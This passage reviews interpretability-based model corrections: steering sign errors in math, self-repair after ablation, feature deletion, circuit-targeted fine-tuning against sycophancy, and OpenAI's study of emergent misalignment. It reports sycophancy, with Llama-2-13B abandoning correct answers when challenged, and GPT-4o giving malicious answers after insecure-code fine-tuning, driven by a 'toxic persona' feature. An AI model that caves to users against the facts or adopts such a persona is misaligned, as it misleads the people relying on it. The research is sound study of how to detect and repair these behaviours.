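The study covers five models and two tasks, computing determinants and integrating by parts. Integration by parts is a calculus method in which every use of the formula adds a minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions, some correct and some with a wrong sign. They used 1,000 to choose the layers, then fixed the layers, predictions and pass marks before scoring the other 2,253. Twenty-three of the 29 predictions came true. Four of the six misses came from Gemma-3-27B, where the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest.

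In every test, the researchers fed a model its own solution up to the sign and recorded only its scores for the next token. The *lead* is the logit of the sign the model originally wrote minus the logit of the other sign. They used the logit lens to calculate the lead after each layer and noted where it peaked. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear final lead, depending on the model and task. It usually peaked there for correct signs too, so a late peak doesn't indicate an error.

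A second readout, direct logit attribution, measures how many logits each layer's output adds to the lead. In most of the models, a few late MLP blocks contributed much more than the others. Agarwal and colleagues sorted these blocks into two types. A *stamp* pushes toward the same sign regardless of which one the model writes, and an *amplifier* pushes toward whichever sign the model is about to write. Among determinant errors, layer 75 of Qwen added 1.74 logits to the lead when the model wrote a minus and subtracted 0.72 when it wrote a plus, so it pushed toward a minus both times. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B added to the lead in both cases, by 1.13 and 2.99 logits.

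Every stamp favored the minus sign. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from written mathematics, which marks negative numbers but usually leaves positive ones unmarked. They haven't measured this in training text, but Qwen already had a minus stamp at layer 78 before instruction tuning.

The two readouts show only what the layers write. To test whether the wrong sign depends on those layers, the researchers took five late MLP blocks in each model and removed the part of their output that separates minus from plus. They did the same with 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits, on held-out determinant errors.

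| Model | Five diagnosed layers | Five random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

The diagnosis passed the causal test on determinants in three models. In Mistral, the diagnosed layers had a clear effect only on errors with a larger lead. In Phi-4, random layers had a larger effect than the diagnosed ones.

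### Subtracting the minus direction

The correction uses a direction from $W_U$, the final matrix that produces the logits:

$$d = W_U[\text{“−”}] - W_U[\text{“+”}].$$

After adjusting $d$ for the final normalization step and scaling it to length 1, the researchers edit the output $h$ of two diagnosed MLP blocks at the position just before the sign:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

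Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes whatever the block writes along the direction. The main results use $\alpha = 3$, which turns a push of 1 toward minus into a push of 2 toward plus.

At that strength, the edit changed the wrong minus sign to a plus in 13 of 14 held-out errors from Llama's integrations. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 66% to nearly 100%. The observed rate falls to 21 of 26 when the cases used to choose the layers are included. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the rate on held-out errors ranged from 4% to 93%.

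Reversing the layers' output had a much larger effect than removing it. The edit flipped the sign in 14 of Llama's 163 held-out determinant errors at $\alpha = 1$ and in 71 at $\alpha = 3$.

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, but this is a weak control. The minus direction is defined by its effect on the two scores, and the edit acts near the end of the network, where little computation remains. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the minus direction, so it barely affects those scores. A stronger control would lower the minus sign's final score by the same amount without editing any layer. In Li and Li's tool-use experiment, adjusting the final scores corrected nearly as many errors as steering did.

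### What happens to correct minus signs

Agarwal and colleagues also applied the edit to correct solutions at the same strength. In each table cell, the first number is for determinants and the second is for integration.

| Model | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121, 21 of 26 | 131 of 138, 24 of 24 | 0 of 72, 0 of 46 |
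| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185, 69 of 91 | 92 of 147, 86 of 114 | 42 of 53, 79 of 85 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84, 33 of 61 | 74 of 126, 64 of 175 | 6 of 62, 0 of 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39, 13 of 35 | 66 of 159, 0 of 50 | 0 of 29, no cases |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173, 4 of 108 | 2 of 176, 0 of 130 | 1 of 23, 0 of 66 |

In Llama, the share of correct minus signs lost was larger than the share of errors corrected. Nine of Llama's 42 flips in wrong determinant solutions also replaced a correct minus sign. The balance in ordinary use would be even worse for a model that solves most problems.

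This follows from how the direction is built, because it represents the difference between minus and plus and contains no information about which sign is correct. The diagnosed layers may not contain that information either. When the researchers copied average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones, matching them by the sign the model had written, they corrected 8 of 189 determinant errors at Llama's layer 79 and none at layer 77. As in the three-component example, a repair would probably need information from earlier layers. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether any direction separates right minus signs from wrong ones.

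The exception is Qwen's integrations, where the edit corrected 13 of 35 errors and broke none of 50 correct minus signs. With only 50 cases, the true rate of breaks could still be almost 6%, slightly above the limit in Li and Li's conditions for a repair. Qwen also never wrote a plus at the tested position in this task, so the test could not show whether the edit would break one.

Even this case isn't yet a usable repair, because the edit acted only at the exact position of each wrong sign, which an annotation procedure had already marked. Someone who knew that position could replace the character without changing the model. On a new problem, a user would need to detect wrong signs or apply the edit at every sign.

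The score also covers only one token, so it measures which sign the model is now more likely to write, not whether the rest of the solution reaches the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue writing in a few cases, and the results agreed with the main test. They couldn't do this at scale because solutions ran to more than 1,000 tokens and, at high strengths, often ended without a readable answer. The direction can therefore control one sign, but whether it can repair a solution is untested.

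### Why Phi-4 hardly moves

Phi-4 had some of the latest peaks of any model, with 97% of determinant errors and all integration errors peaking in the last quarter, but its signs almost never changed. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this from the first batch of cases. They conclude that localization does not imply steerability.

For Phi-4, however, "localized" means that the lead peaks late according to the logit lens, which shows when the sign becomes visible but not which layers cause it. In the ablation test, the diagnosed layers did no better than random ones. Phi-4 is therefore better evidence against relying on the logit lens than against corrections based on a causally confirmed site. Llama is clearer evidence against such corrections, since its diagnosed layers passed the ablation test and editing them still broke nearly every correct minus.

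The size of Phi-4's lead is one of two properties that explain most of its resistance. On determinant errors, its median lead was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one, while most of the other models had medians between 0.5 and 7.5. In the first batch, the edit cut Phi-4's lead roughly in half but reversed its sign only in the two cases with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

The other property is redundancy. On determinants, fifteen MLP blocks pushed toward the written sign, and the two that the researchers edited supplied only 19% of the total push. Ablating all fifteen lowered the lead by an average of only 1.34 logits. Even when the researchers calculated the edit's strength separately for each case, based on how that case responded to the edit, they flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

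The results don't support Agarwal and colleagues' further proposal that subtraction generally works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Llama's layer 79 is the clearest amplifier, yet Llama had the highest flip rate on integration. Qwen has the clearest stamps, but its flip rate was lower than Llama's on both tasks. The distinction was more useful for predicting side effects on determinants, where the edit flipped none of Qwen's 104 wrong plus signs but 29 of Llama's 68.

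### How later layers compensate for an ablation

Removing the sign component from one layer at a time had little effect in most models. In Qwen, removing it from the strongest single layer lowered the lead on determinants by 0.46 logits, compared with 2.52 for all five layers together. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network change what they contribute to compensate for an ablated one. But five layers that each contribute up to 0.46 logits could add up to 2.3 logits without any compensation. Most of the difference could therefore be redundancy, with several layers always contributing in the same direction.

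Detecting compensation by later components requires two measurements. The *direct effect* is how much a component directly adds to the answer's score, and the *total effect* is how much ablating the component changes that score after all later layers recompute their outputs. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

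McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They found two kinds of compensation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't be the only reason networks develop this ability.

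Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is ablated, a less drastic change than ablating a whole attention layer. The effect appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later layers overcorrected, and ablating a helpful head raised the score of the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, which makes it larger. If the right token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase restores 0.3 logits without any other component changing.

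An important site can look unimportant if other parts of the network compensate for its removal. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads that mainly copy the right name reduces this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The effect of removing all eleven heads is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

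Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. Ablating a backup has a larger effect in the second test, while ablating an irrelevant head has little effect in either. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads, which must already be known.

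Backups needn't be inactive until an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are *counterweights*, which already oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81, the contribution $E$ followed a line,

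$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

and 52 of the slopes $\gamma$ were negative, which is the mark of a counterweight. With $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, for example, a component contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 3 at full reversal. After a single ablation, it would look as if the component had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

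The lines also predicted the intermediate steps well, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The proportion of counterweights can't be generalized much, because Ahmad and colleagues had picked components connected with words for truth and falsity. But if such lines are common, a researcher could measure how later components respond to a small correction and estimate how much of a larger correction they would cancel.

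Neighboring layers show a similar effect even without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. They suggest that this is why steering often needs large strengths, but they didn't test it on steering. It doesn't explain Phi-4's resistance, since they didn't find the pattern in the Phi models.

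Compensation can also weaken a correction, because an edit at a site that matters may achieve much less than its direct effect suggests.

### When the correction is a deletion

Compensation by later layers is less misleading when the ablation is the intended correction. The total effect understates how much a component normally contributes, but it includes the later layers' response, so it measures how the output will change if the component is removed permanently.

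SHIFT, a method from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, makes use of this. It is meant for classifiers that have learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the model's activations into SAE features and find the ones that causally affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect those features and judge which of them are irrelevant to the task.
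3. Ablate the irrelevant features.

Marks and colleagues improved how well a classifier generalized by ablating some of its features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the method with a model that tells doctors from nurses partly by the gender of the person in the text. In that example, someone would ablate the features that respond to feminine pronouns.

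A small calculation shows why deletion can be enough. Let $p$ be the evidence from a person's job description, with 1 for a doctor and −1 for a nurse, and let $g$ be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Suppose the classifier computes

$$s = p + 2g$$

and answers "doctor" if $s$ is above 0. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, it is always right. For a male nurse, however, $s = -1 + 2 = 1$, and the classifier wrongly answers "doctor". For a female doctor, $s = 1 - 2 = -1$, and it wrongly answers "nurse". Setting $g$ to zero leaves $s = p$, which is right for all four kinds of people.

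Ablating $g$ serves as both diagnosis and correction. It shows that the classifier relies on gender, and keeping the ablation in place stops it from doing so. Nobody has to find a new value for the feature or decide which inputs need the edit, because gender is never a valid reason for the answer. The person in the second step also doesn't need examples of male nurses, because they are judging features. The push toward a minus sign is different because it is necessary whenever minus is correct.

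Qwen's stamps push toward a minus sign whether or not it is correct, but deleting them could also remove correct answers. The edit at those layers broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs on determinants, which suggests that many correct answers depended on the push. The edit doesn't test deletion exactly, because $\alpha = 3$ reverses the stamps instead of only removing them.

Deletion also works only if the model already uses the right evidence. If the classifier had learned $s = 2g$, ablating $g$ would make it score everyone zero, and it would need further training to use the job description. The unwanted cue must also be separable from everything else. Marks and colleagues use SAE features because attention heads and neurons often combine several unrelated meanings, so ablating one could remove useful evidence along with the bias.

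The person also has to recognize every feature that carries the cue. A feature for feminine pronouns is easy to identify, but gender can also affect the answer through first names or hobbies, and a feature for a hobby may look unrelated to gender. The method is safer in a single-task classifier than in a general language model. A doctor-or-nurse classifier can do its task without gender information, but a chat model uses that information to choose the right pronoun, so permanently ablating the same features there would cause new errors.

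## Fine-tuning only the components that a diagnosis selects

Deleting a component is too drastic if the model also needs it for correct answers. An alternative is to retrain it. Many researchers follow a recipe known as locate-then-update:

1. Find the *circuit* for a task, the smallest set of components and connections that can reproduce the model's behavior on it.
2. Freeze all the other weights.
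3. Fine-tune the circuit on examples of the wanted behavior.

People expect fine-tuning only the selected circuit to teach the model the task better, because training changes only the weights that matter for it, and to harm other abilities less, because most weights stay fixed. But freezing most of a model limits the harm whichever weights are trained, so fine-tuning the circuit has to do better than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size, as well as better than full fine-tuning.

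### Heads linked to sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied chat models that answer a question correctly and then back down when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B apologized almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect by holding the others fixed. They replaced the head's output with its value on a prompt where the user says "I do think that's right", then measured how much the model's preference for an apology fell. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Ablating heads one after another, starting with the most influential, lowered the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

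They then trained only the top 64 heads, using examples of defending right answers and apologizing for wrong ones. They call this *pinpoint tuning*. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B kept its correct answers when challenged, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Weights trained | Did not apologize | Kept the right answer | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
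| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 diagnosed heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads (average of five draws) | 60.1% | 74.1% | – |
| LoRA on the whole model | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the diagnosed heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

Training random heads produced most of the improvement, but training the diagnosed heads did better. The diagnosed heads scored 2.7 standard deviations above the random average on keeping the right answer. The comparison used only five random draws, but it is some of the better evidence that a diagnosis can improve training.

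The evidence that pinpoint tuning reduces collateral damage is weaker. Before any challenge, the original model answered 49.0% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% after training the diagnosed heads and 49.5% after training random ones. LoRA on the whole model also preserved math ability. Pinpoint tuning may therefore protect other abilities mainly because the update is small. Full fine-tuning did far more damage, especially in Mistral-7B, whose accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 66% to 8%, compared with 67% after pinpoint tuning.

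The repair was also narrow, since both pinpoint tuning and full fine-tuning mainly changed how the model reacts to one form of challenge. On another benchmark, where users state an opinion before asking a question, Llama-2-13B agreed with them 83.5% of the time before training, 81.3% after pinpoint tuning, and 80.7% after full fine-tuning.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeats pinpoint tuning as a baseline, training 32 of a model's 576 attention heads. Sycophancy fell from 24% to 3% on one test. In a separate check, the sycophancy rate was 43% with the 32 diagnosed heads zeroed and 59% with 32 random heads zeroed. This supports the diagnosis, but an ablation can't show that these are the best heads to train.

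### Heads chosen by a short training run

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, choose heads by training instead of patching. They first multiply the output $z$ of every head by learned factors,

$$z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z,$$

where $\odot$ means that each number in $z$ has its own factor. A penalty keeps most of the adjustments $A$ close to zero. They select the 3% of heads with the largest adjustments, discard the factors, and train one fixed vector to add to each selected head's output. The result resembles inference-time intervention, except that training finds both the heads and the directions.

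Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on three models with at most 500 training examples per task. The tasks were TruthfulQA, questions about family relationships, and questions that require reasoning from a made-up fact. Average accuracy was about 38% without training and 73.4% with LoFiT. The same training raised accuracy to 69.4% at randomly chosen attention heads, almost nine-tenths of LoFiT's gain, and to 71.9% at heads chosen by probes.

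The advantage of selected heads over random ones depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B scored 58.1% with the selected heads and 46.6% with random ones. On family relationships, Llama 2-13B did slightly better with random heads (90.7% against 89.7%). When Yin and colleagues trained heads selected for a different task, accuracy on TruthfulQA and on the made-up facts was lower in all three models, sometimes below the level of random heads. The selection therefore contains task-specific information for at least two of the three tasks.

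LoFiT also had few side effects. After LoFiT training on TruthfulQA, a chat version of Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5% on three other question sets, compared with 60.0% before training and 58.8% after LoRA. But LoFiT trains only about 12,000 parameters in this model, while LoRA trains millions, so the size of the update could again explain the difference between the two methods.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, separates the two explanations better. It compares training a circuit's most important weights with training an equal number of random weights. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, training random weights gave 0.1 points higher task accuracy on average. The researchers measured damage by perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a perplexity of 11.05 before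 training. After training on 500 yes-or-no questions, its perplexity was 12.0–14.1 with circuit weights, 11.7–13.9 with random weights and 14.2–22.0 with all weights. Freezing most of the model reduced the damage about equally whether or not a diagnosis had chosen what to freeze.

### Circuits that change during training

Locate-then-update assumes that the components that matter before training will still matter afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by repeatedly finding the circuit while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They trained each model on two tasks at the same time: a target task and one whose performance they wanted to preserve, usually the science questions of OpenBookQA.

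Their components are single weight matrices. The importance $I(i \to j)$ of a connection between two components is the change in the output logits when they patch that connection. They use three measures:

- *Circuit distance* adds up how much the importance of every connection changes between the weights $\theta$ and the later weights $\theta'$:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_\theta(i \to j) - I_{\theta'}(i \to j) \right|.$$

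- *Circuit stability* is the average rank correlation $\rho$ between circuits found with two random subsets of the examples, $s$ and $s'$. A low value means that the circuit depends heavily on which examples the researchers use:

$$\text{CS} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(C_s, C_{s'})\right].$$

- *Circuit conflict* measures how much two tasks compete for the same components. The researchers write the circuits for the target task and the preserved task as logical formulas, $\Phi_t$ and $\Phi_p$. Each consists of clauses such as "A or B is active". The conflict is the size of the smallest set of clauses in $\Phi_t \wedge \Phi_p$ that can't all be true together. Two tasks can share component A without a conflict if one of them can use B instead.

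The table shows distance (in units of $10^{-5}$) and stability in Mistral-7B for two tasks that rely mostly on attention and two that rely more on stored facts.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
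| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits, which they associate with skills, move during training, while MLP circuits, which they associate with knowledge, mostly stay where they are. Circuits changed even when the model was trained on examples it had already answered correctly. One exception to the pattern is a task that requires choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, where the MLP circuit changed slightly more than the attention circuit (0.95 against 0.89).

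"Migration" may also be too strong a word for what circuit distance measures. Suppose two connections have importances of 0.6 and 0.2. If training swaps them, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If training raises them to 1.0 and 0.6, the distance is also 0.8, but the first connection is still more important, and the old circuit would remain a good guide to what to train. This matters because earlier research, cited in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits instead of creating new ones.

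Some of the measured distance may also be noise. After training on arithmetic, the stability of the attention circuit was only 0.45, so two sets of examples gave quite different rankings of the connections in the same model. Comparing circuits from two sets before any training would show how much distance arises when the weights don't change.

### Results with diagnosed and random components

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether the old circuit is a useful guide by comparing three approaches: training all weights, training only the circuit's components, and training the same number of random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit had no clear advantage over random components. With between 500 and 4,000 trainable components, accuracy was 71–76% for the circuit and 72–75% for the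 random selection. The researchers report that the circuit did better only at 3,000 to 3,500 components, which is almost 80% of the total and therefore close to full fine-tuning.

This experiment provides little evidence about collateral damage. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 24–27% with either selection, and guessing among its four options would give 25%. If the model is only guessing, neither selection has preserved its ability to answer these questions, so the test can't show which one protects that ability better.

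They then asked why other studies report that a diagnosis helps. Many of those studies concern fact editing or unlearning, where the relevant circuits are mostly in MLP blocks. If these circuits change little during fine-tuning, a circuit found beforehand could still show which components to tune, and successes with facts would create an "illusion of effectiveness" for the method as a whole. To test this, they made Mistral-7B unlearn either hazardous biology or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern.

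| Target | Trained components | Target answers wrong | OpenBookQA | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | all | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Pattern | all | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Pattern | random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Pattern | circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

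The circuit's advantage over random components was larger for biology, as they predicted, but it was small in both cases. For biology, it was 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 for the pattern. They report one representative run out of five, which makes differences this small hard to judge. The biology test also leaves little room for improvement, because a model that guesses among four options gets 75% wrong.

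In both tasks, training only the diagnosed circuit increased the distances by about 25% compared with full training. The researchers suggest that the old circuit omits components that full training would have used, so the trainable ones must change more to compensate. Training random selections of components also increased the distances. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it also suggests that any tight restriction has a similar effect.

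The contrast between knowledge and skills doesn't explain all the evidence. Pinpoint tuning and LoFiT train only attention heads, yet in both methods, training the selected heads worked better on average than training random ones. Lee and colleagues found that even knowing the true location of facts stored in MLP blocks didn't help.

### Predicting the circuit after training

If the problem is that circuits change during fine-tuning, a circuit found after fine-tuning should be a better guide. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the whole model, finding the circuit in the result, and then going back to the original model to train only that circuit. With arithmetic as the target task, this improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The method requires a full fine-tuning run to decide what to fine-tune, so it isn't practical, but the result supports the idea that it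 matters when the diagnosis is made.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit instead. The problem is clearest with a new skill, for which the model has no circuit yet. Patching the untrained model still produces a ranking of components, but researchers who follow it may freeze the weights that the skill will need.

Their method starts with a tiny training run, one pass through 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$. Let $E(\theta)$ be a component's importance and $S(\theta)$ its gradient, which shows how the importance responds to changes in the weights. They estimate the importance after full training as

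$$E(\theta_{\text{after}}) \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $K$ is the number of such small steps that full training would amount to. Since nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, they average the results for ten values.

Suppose one component has an importance of 0.10, which rises by 0.02 per step at first and by 0.01 per step at the end. After $K = 20$ steps, its predicted importance is 0.10 + ½(0.02 + 0.01) × 20 = 0.40. Another component starts at 0.30 but loses 0.005 per step, so its predicted importance is 0.20. Selecting by predicted importance would therefore choose the first component, although a diagnosis of the original model would choose the second.

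Chen, Zhu and Wang report that this method guides fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than existing localization methods. They also compared it with the simpler method of locating components directly in the slightly trained model, and found that the advantage of extrapolating grew as tasks became harder. The formula assumes that training will continue roughly in the direction of its first small step, which is less certain when training runs longer.

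Fine-tuning a circuit that better predicts change doesn't always lead to higher accuracy. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, a gradient-based search found an arithmetic circuit with a distance of 1.27 during training, compared with 1.55 for a circuit found by another search. Final accuracy was 73% and 74%, respectively.

### Patches from a finished specialist

Asiaee avoids the problem of outdated circuits by waiting until fine-tuning is complete, then patching activations from the fine-tuned copy, called the specialist, into the base model. The main experiments use Pythia-410M, with its 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks as candidates. The specialist's gain is the increase over the base model in the log-probability of the reference answer followed by an end-of-text token.

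| Subject | Gain recovered by five components | Share of the gain from the end token |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 34% | 6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 93% | 89% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 103% | 62% |

Five components recovered over 90% of the gain in two subjects, but most of that gain came from learning to stop after the answer. The specialists had learned little about the subjects. On MMLU, the specialist's accuracy was 23.9%, compared with 25% for chance, and on PubMedQA it answered "yes" 99.7% of the time. In math, where stopping accounted for little of the gain, five components recovered only a third of the gain. Three subjects are too few to establish a rule, but changing a model's output format may require only a few components, while learning a new way to work through problems may require many more.

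Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters at different places, with exactly the same number of parameters for each placement. The comparison covers nine parameter counts, from about 390,000 to 4.7 million, and three training seeds. The table shows the average loss on test questions, where lower is better.

| Where the adapter goes | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with the heads that patching ranked highest | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
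| All 24 layers, at a lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Layers whose weights full fine-tuning changed most | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Layers whose activations differ most between subjects | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |

The layers selected by patching were the worst of the five placements for math. For the other two subjects they had the lowest average loss, but their advantage over random layers was smaller than the variation between seeds. Asiaee also tried adapters in only one to three layers, where the choice of location might matter more. Random layers did slightly better in that test, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

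MMLU was a weak test of placement because every adapter learned the task almost completely. At its best size, each placement recovered more than 99.8% of the specialist's gain. On GSM8K, each recovered only 87–88%, although patching all 408 components reproduced the specialist's score. The shortfall on GSM8K could come from a limitation the adapters share or from their short training on only 256 examples.

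The adapters also didn't follow the diagnosis very closely. Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads, even though most of the top-ranked components were MLP blocks when Asiaee patched each component separately. LoRA then trained the whole layer, including the heads that patching had ranked low. Another adapter followed the diagnosis more closely by training only the highest-ranked head in each of 18 layers of a PubMedQA model, with about as many parameters as a whole-layer adapter. Its average loss was lower (1.010 against 1.287), but one of the three seeds showed no difference. There was no comparison with random heads, so the lower loss could also come from training heads instead of whole layers.

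### When the old location is still useful

Path patching can only find a mechanism that already exists. It suits sycophancy well because Llama-2 already apologizes almost every time, so training only has to weaken that behavior. After pinpoint tuning, the direct effect of one of the most influential heads fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, so training changed the mechanism that the diagnosis found.

Prakash and colleagues also start with an ability that a model partly has. They take math problems that the model solves only some of the time and compare a correct solution with an incorrect one to find the word where the reasoning goes wrong. In one problem about absent pupils, following "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" leads to the right answer, and "no" leads to a wrong one. They then search for components that favor the right word when their output is doubled, and train only those.

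Fine-tuning only the selected components improved accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems built from templates, by up to 11.4%. It changed as little as 1.59% of the components and had little effect on general knowledge. The test problems share their templates with the training and validation data, so they mostly measure whether the improvement carries over to new versions of familiar problems.

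Their search also differs from ordinary patching because it identifies components that would help if they were stronger, which training can make them. LoFiT similarly chooses heads by how much a short training run changes them. Both methods look for components where a correction could work, which may not be the ones that currently produce the behavior. Only this kind of diagnosis makes sense for a new skill, because no components produce it yet.

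An adapter may be unable to learn a skill at a given site, even if the diagnosis correctly predicts that training would put the skill there. LoFiT adds the same vector to a head's output on every input. This can make a model generally more likely to give true answers, but by itself it can't make the head compute something new that depends on the input. Asiaee's formal bound has a separate term for this limit on what an adapter can compute. An experiment could measure how much the site and the kind of adapter each matter by training several kinds of adapter at both diagnosed and random sites, for an existing behavior and for a new skill.

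## How laboratories and practitioners use diagnoses to correct models

Ordinary fine-tuning can sometimes repair a model without anyone choosing where to intervene inside it, even when a diagnosis has found a promising place. This happened in OpenAI's work on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model and tried to reverse the damage.

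### Persona features and a short retraining

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then compared the original model with versions fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice:

1. They ran the models on 44 open-ended questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.
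3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the bad answers became rarer.
4. They read the texts that activate the ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Picking the best ten of 1,000 features exaggerates their measured effect, but the same features worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, which is unlikely to be luck. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made up to 62% of answers misaligned in aligned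 models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

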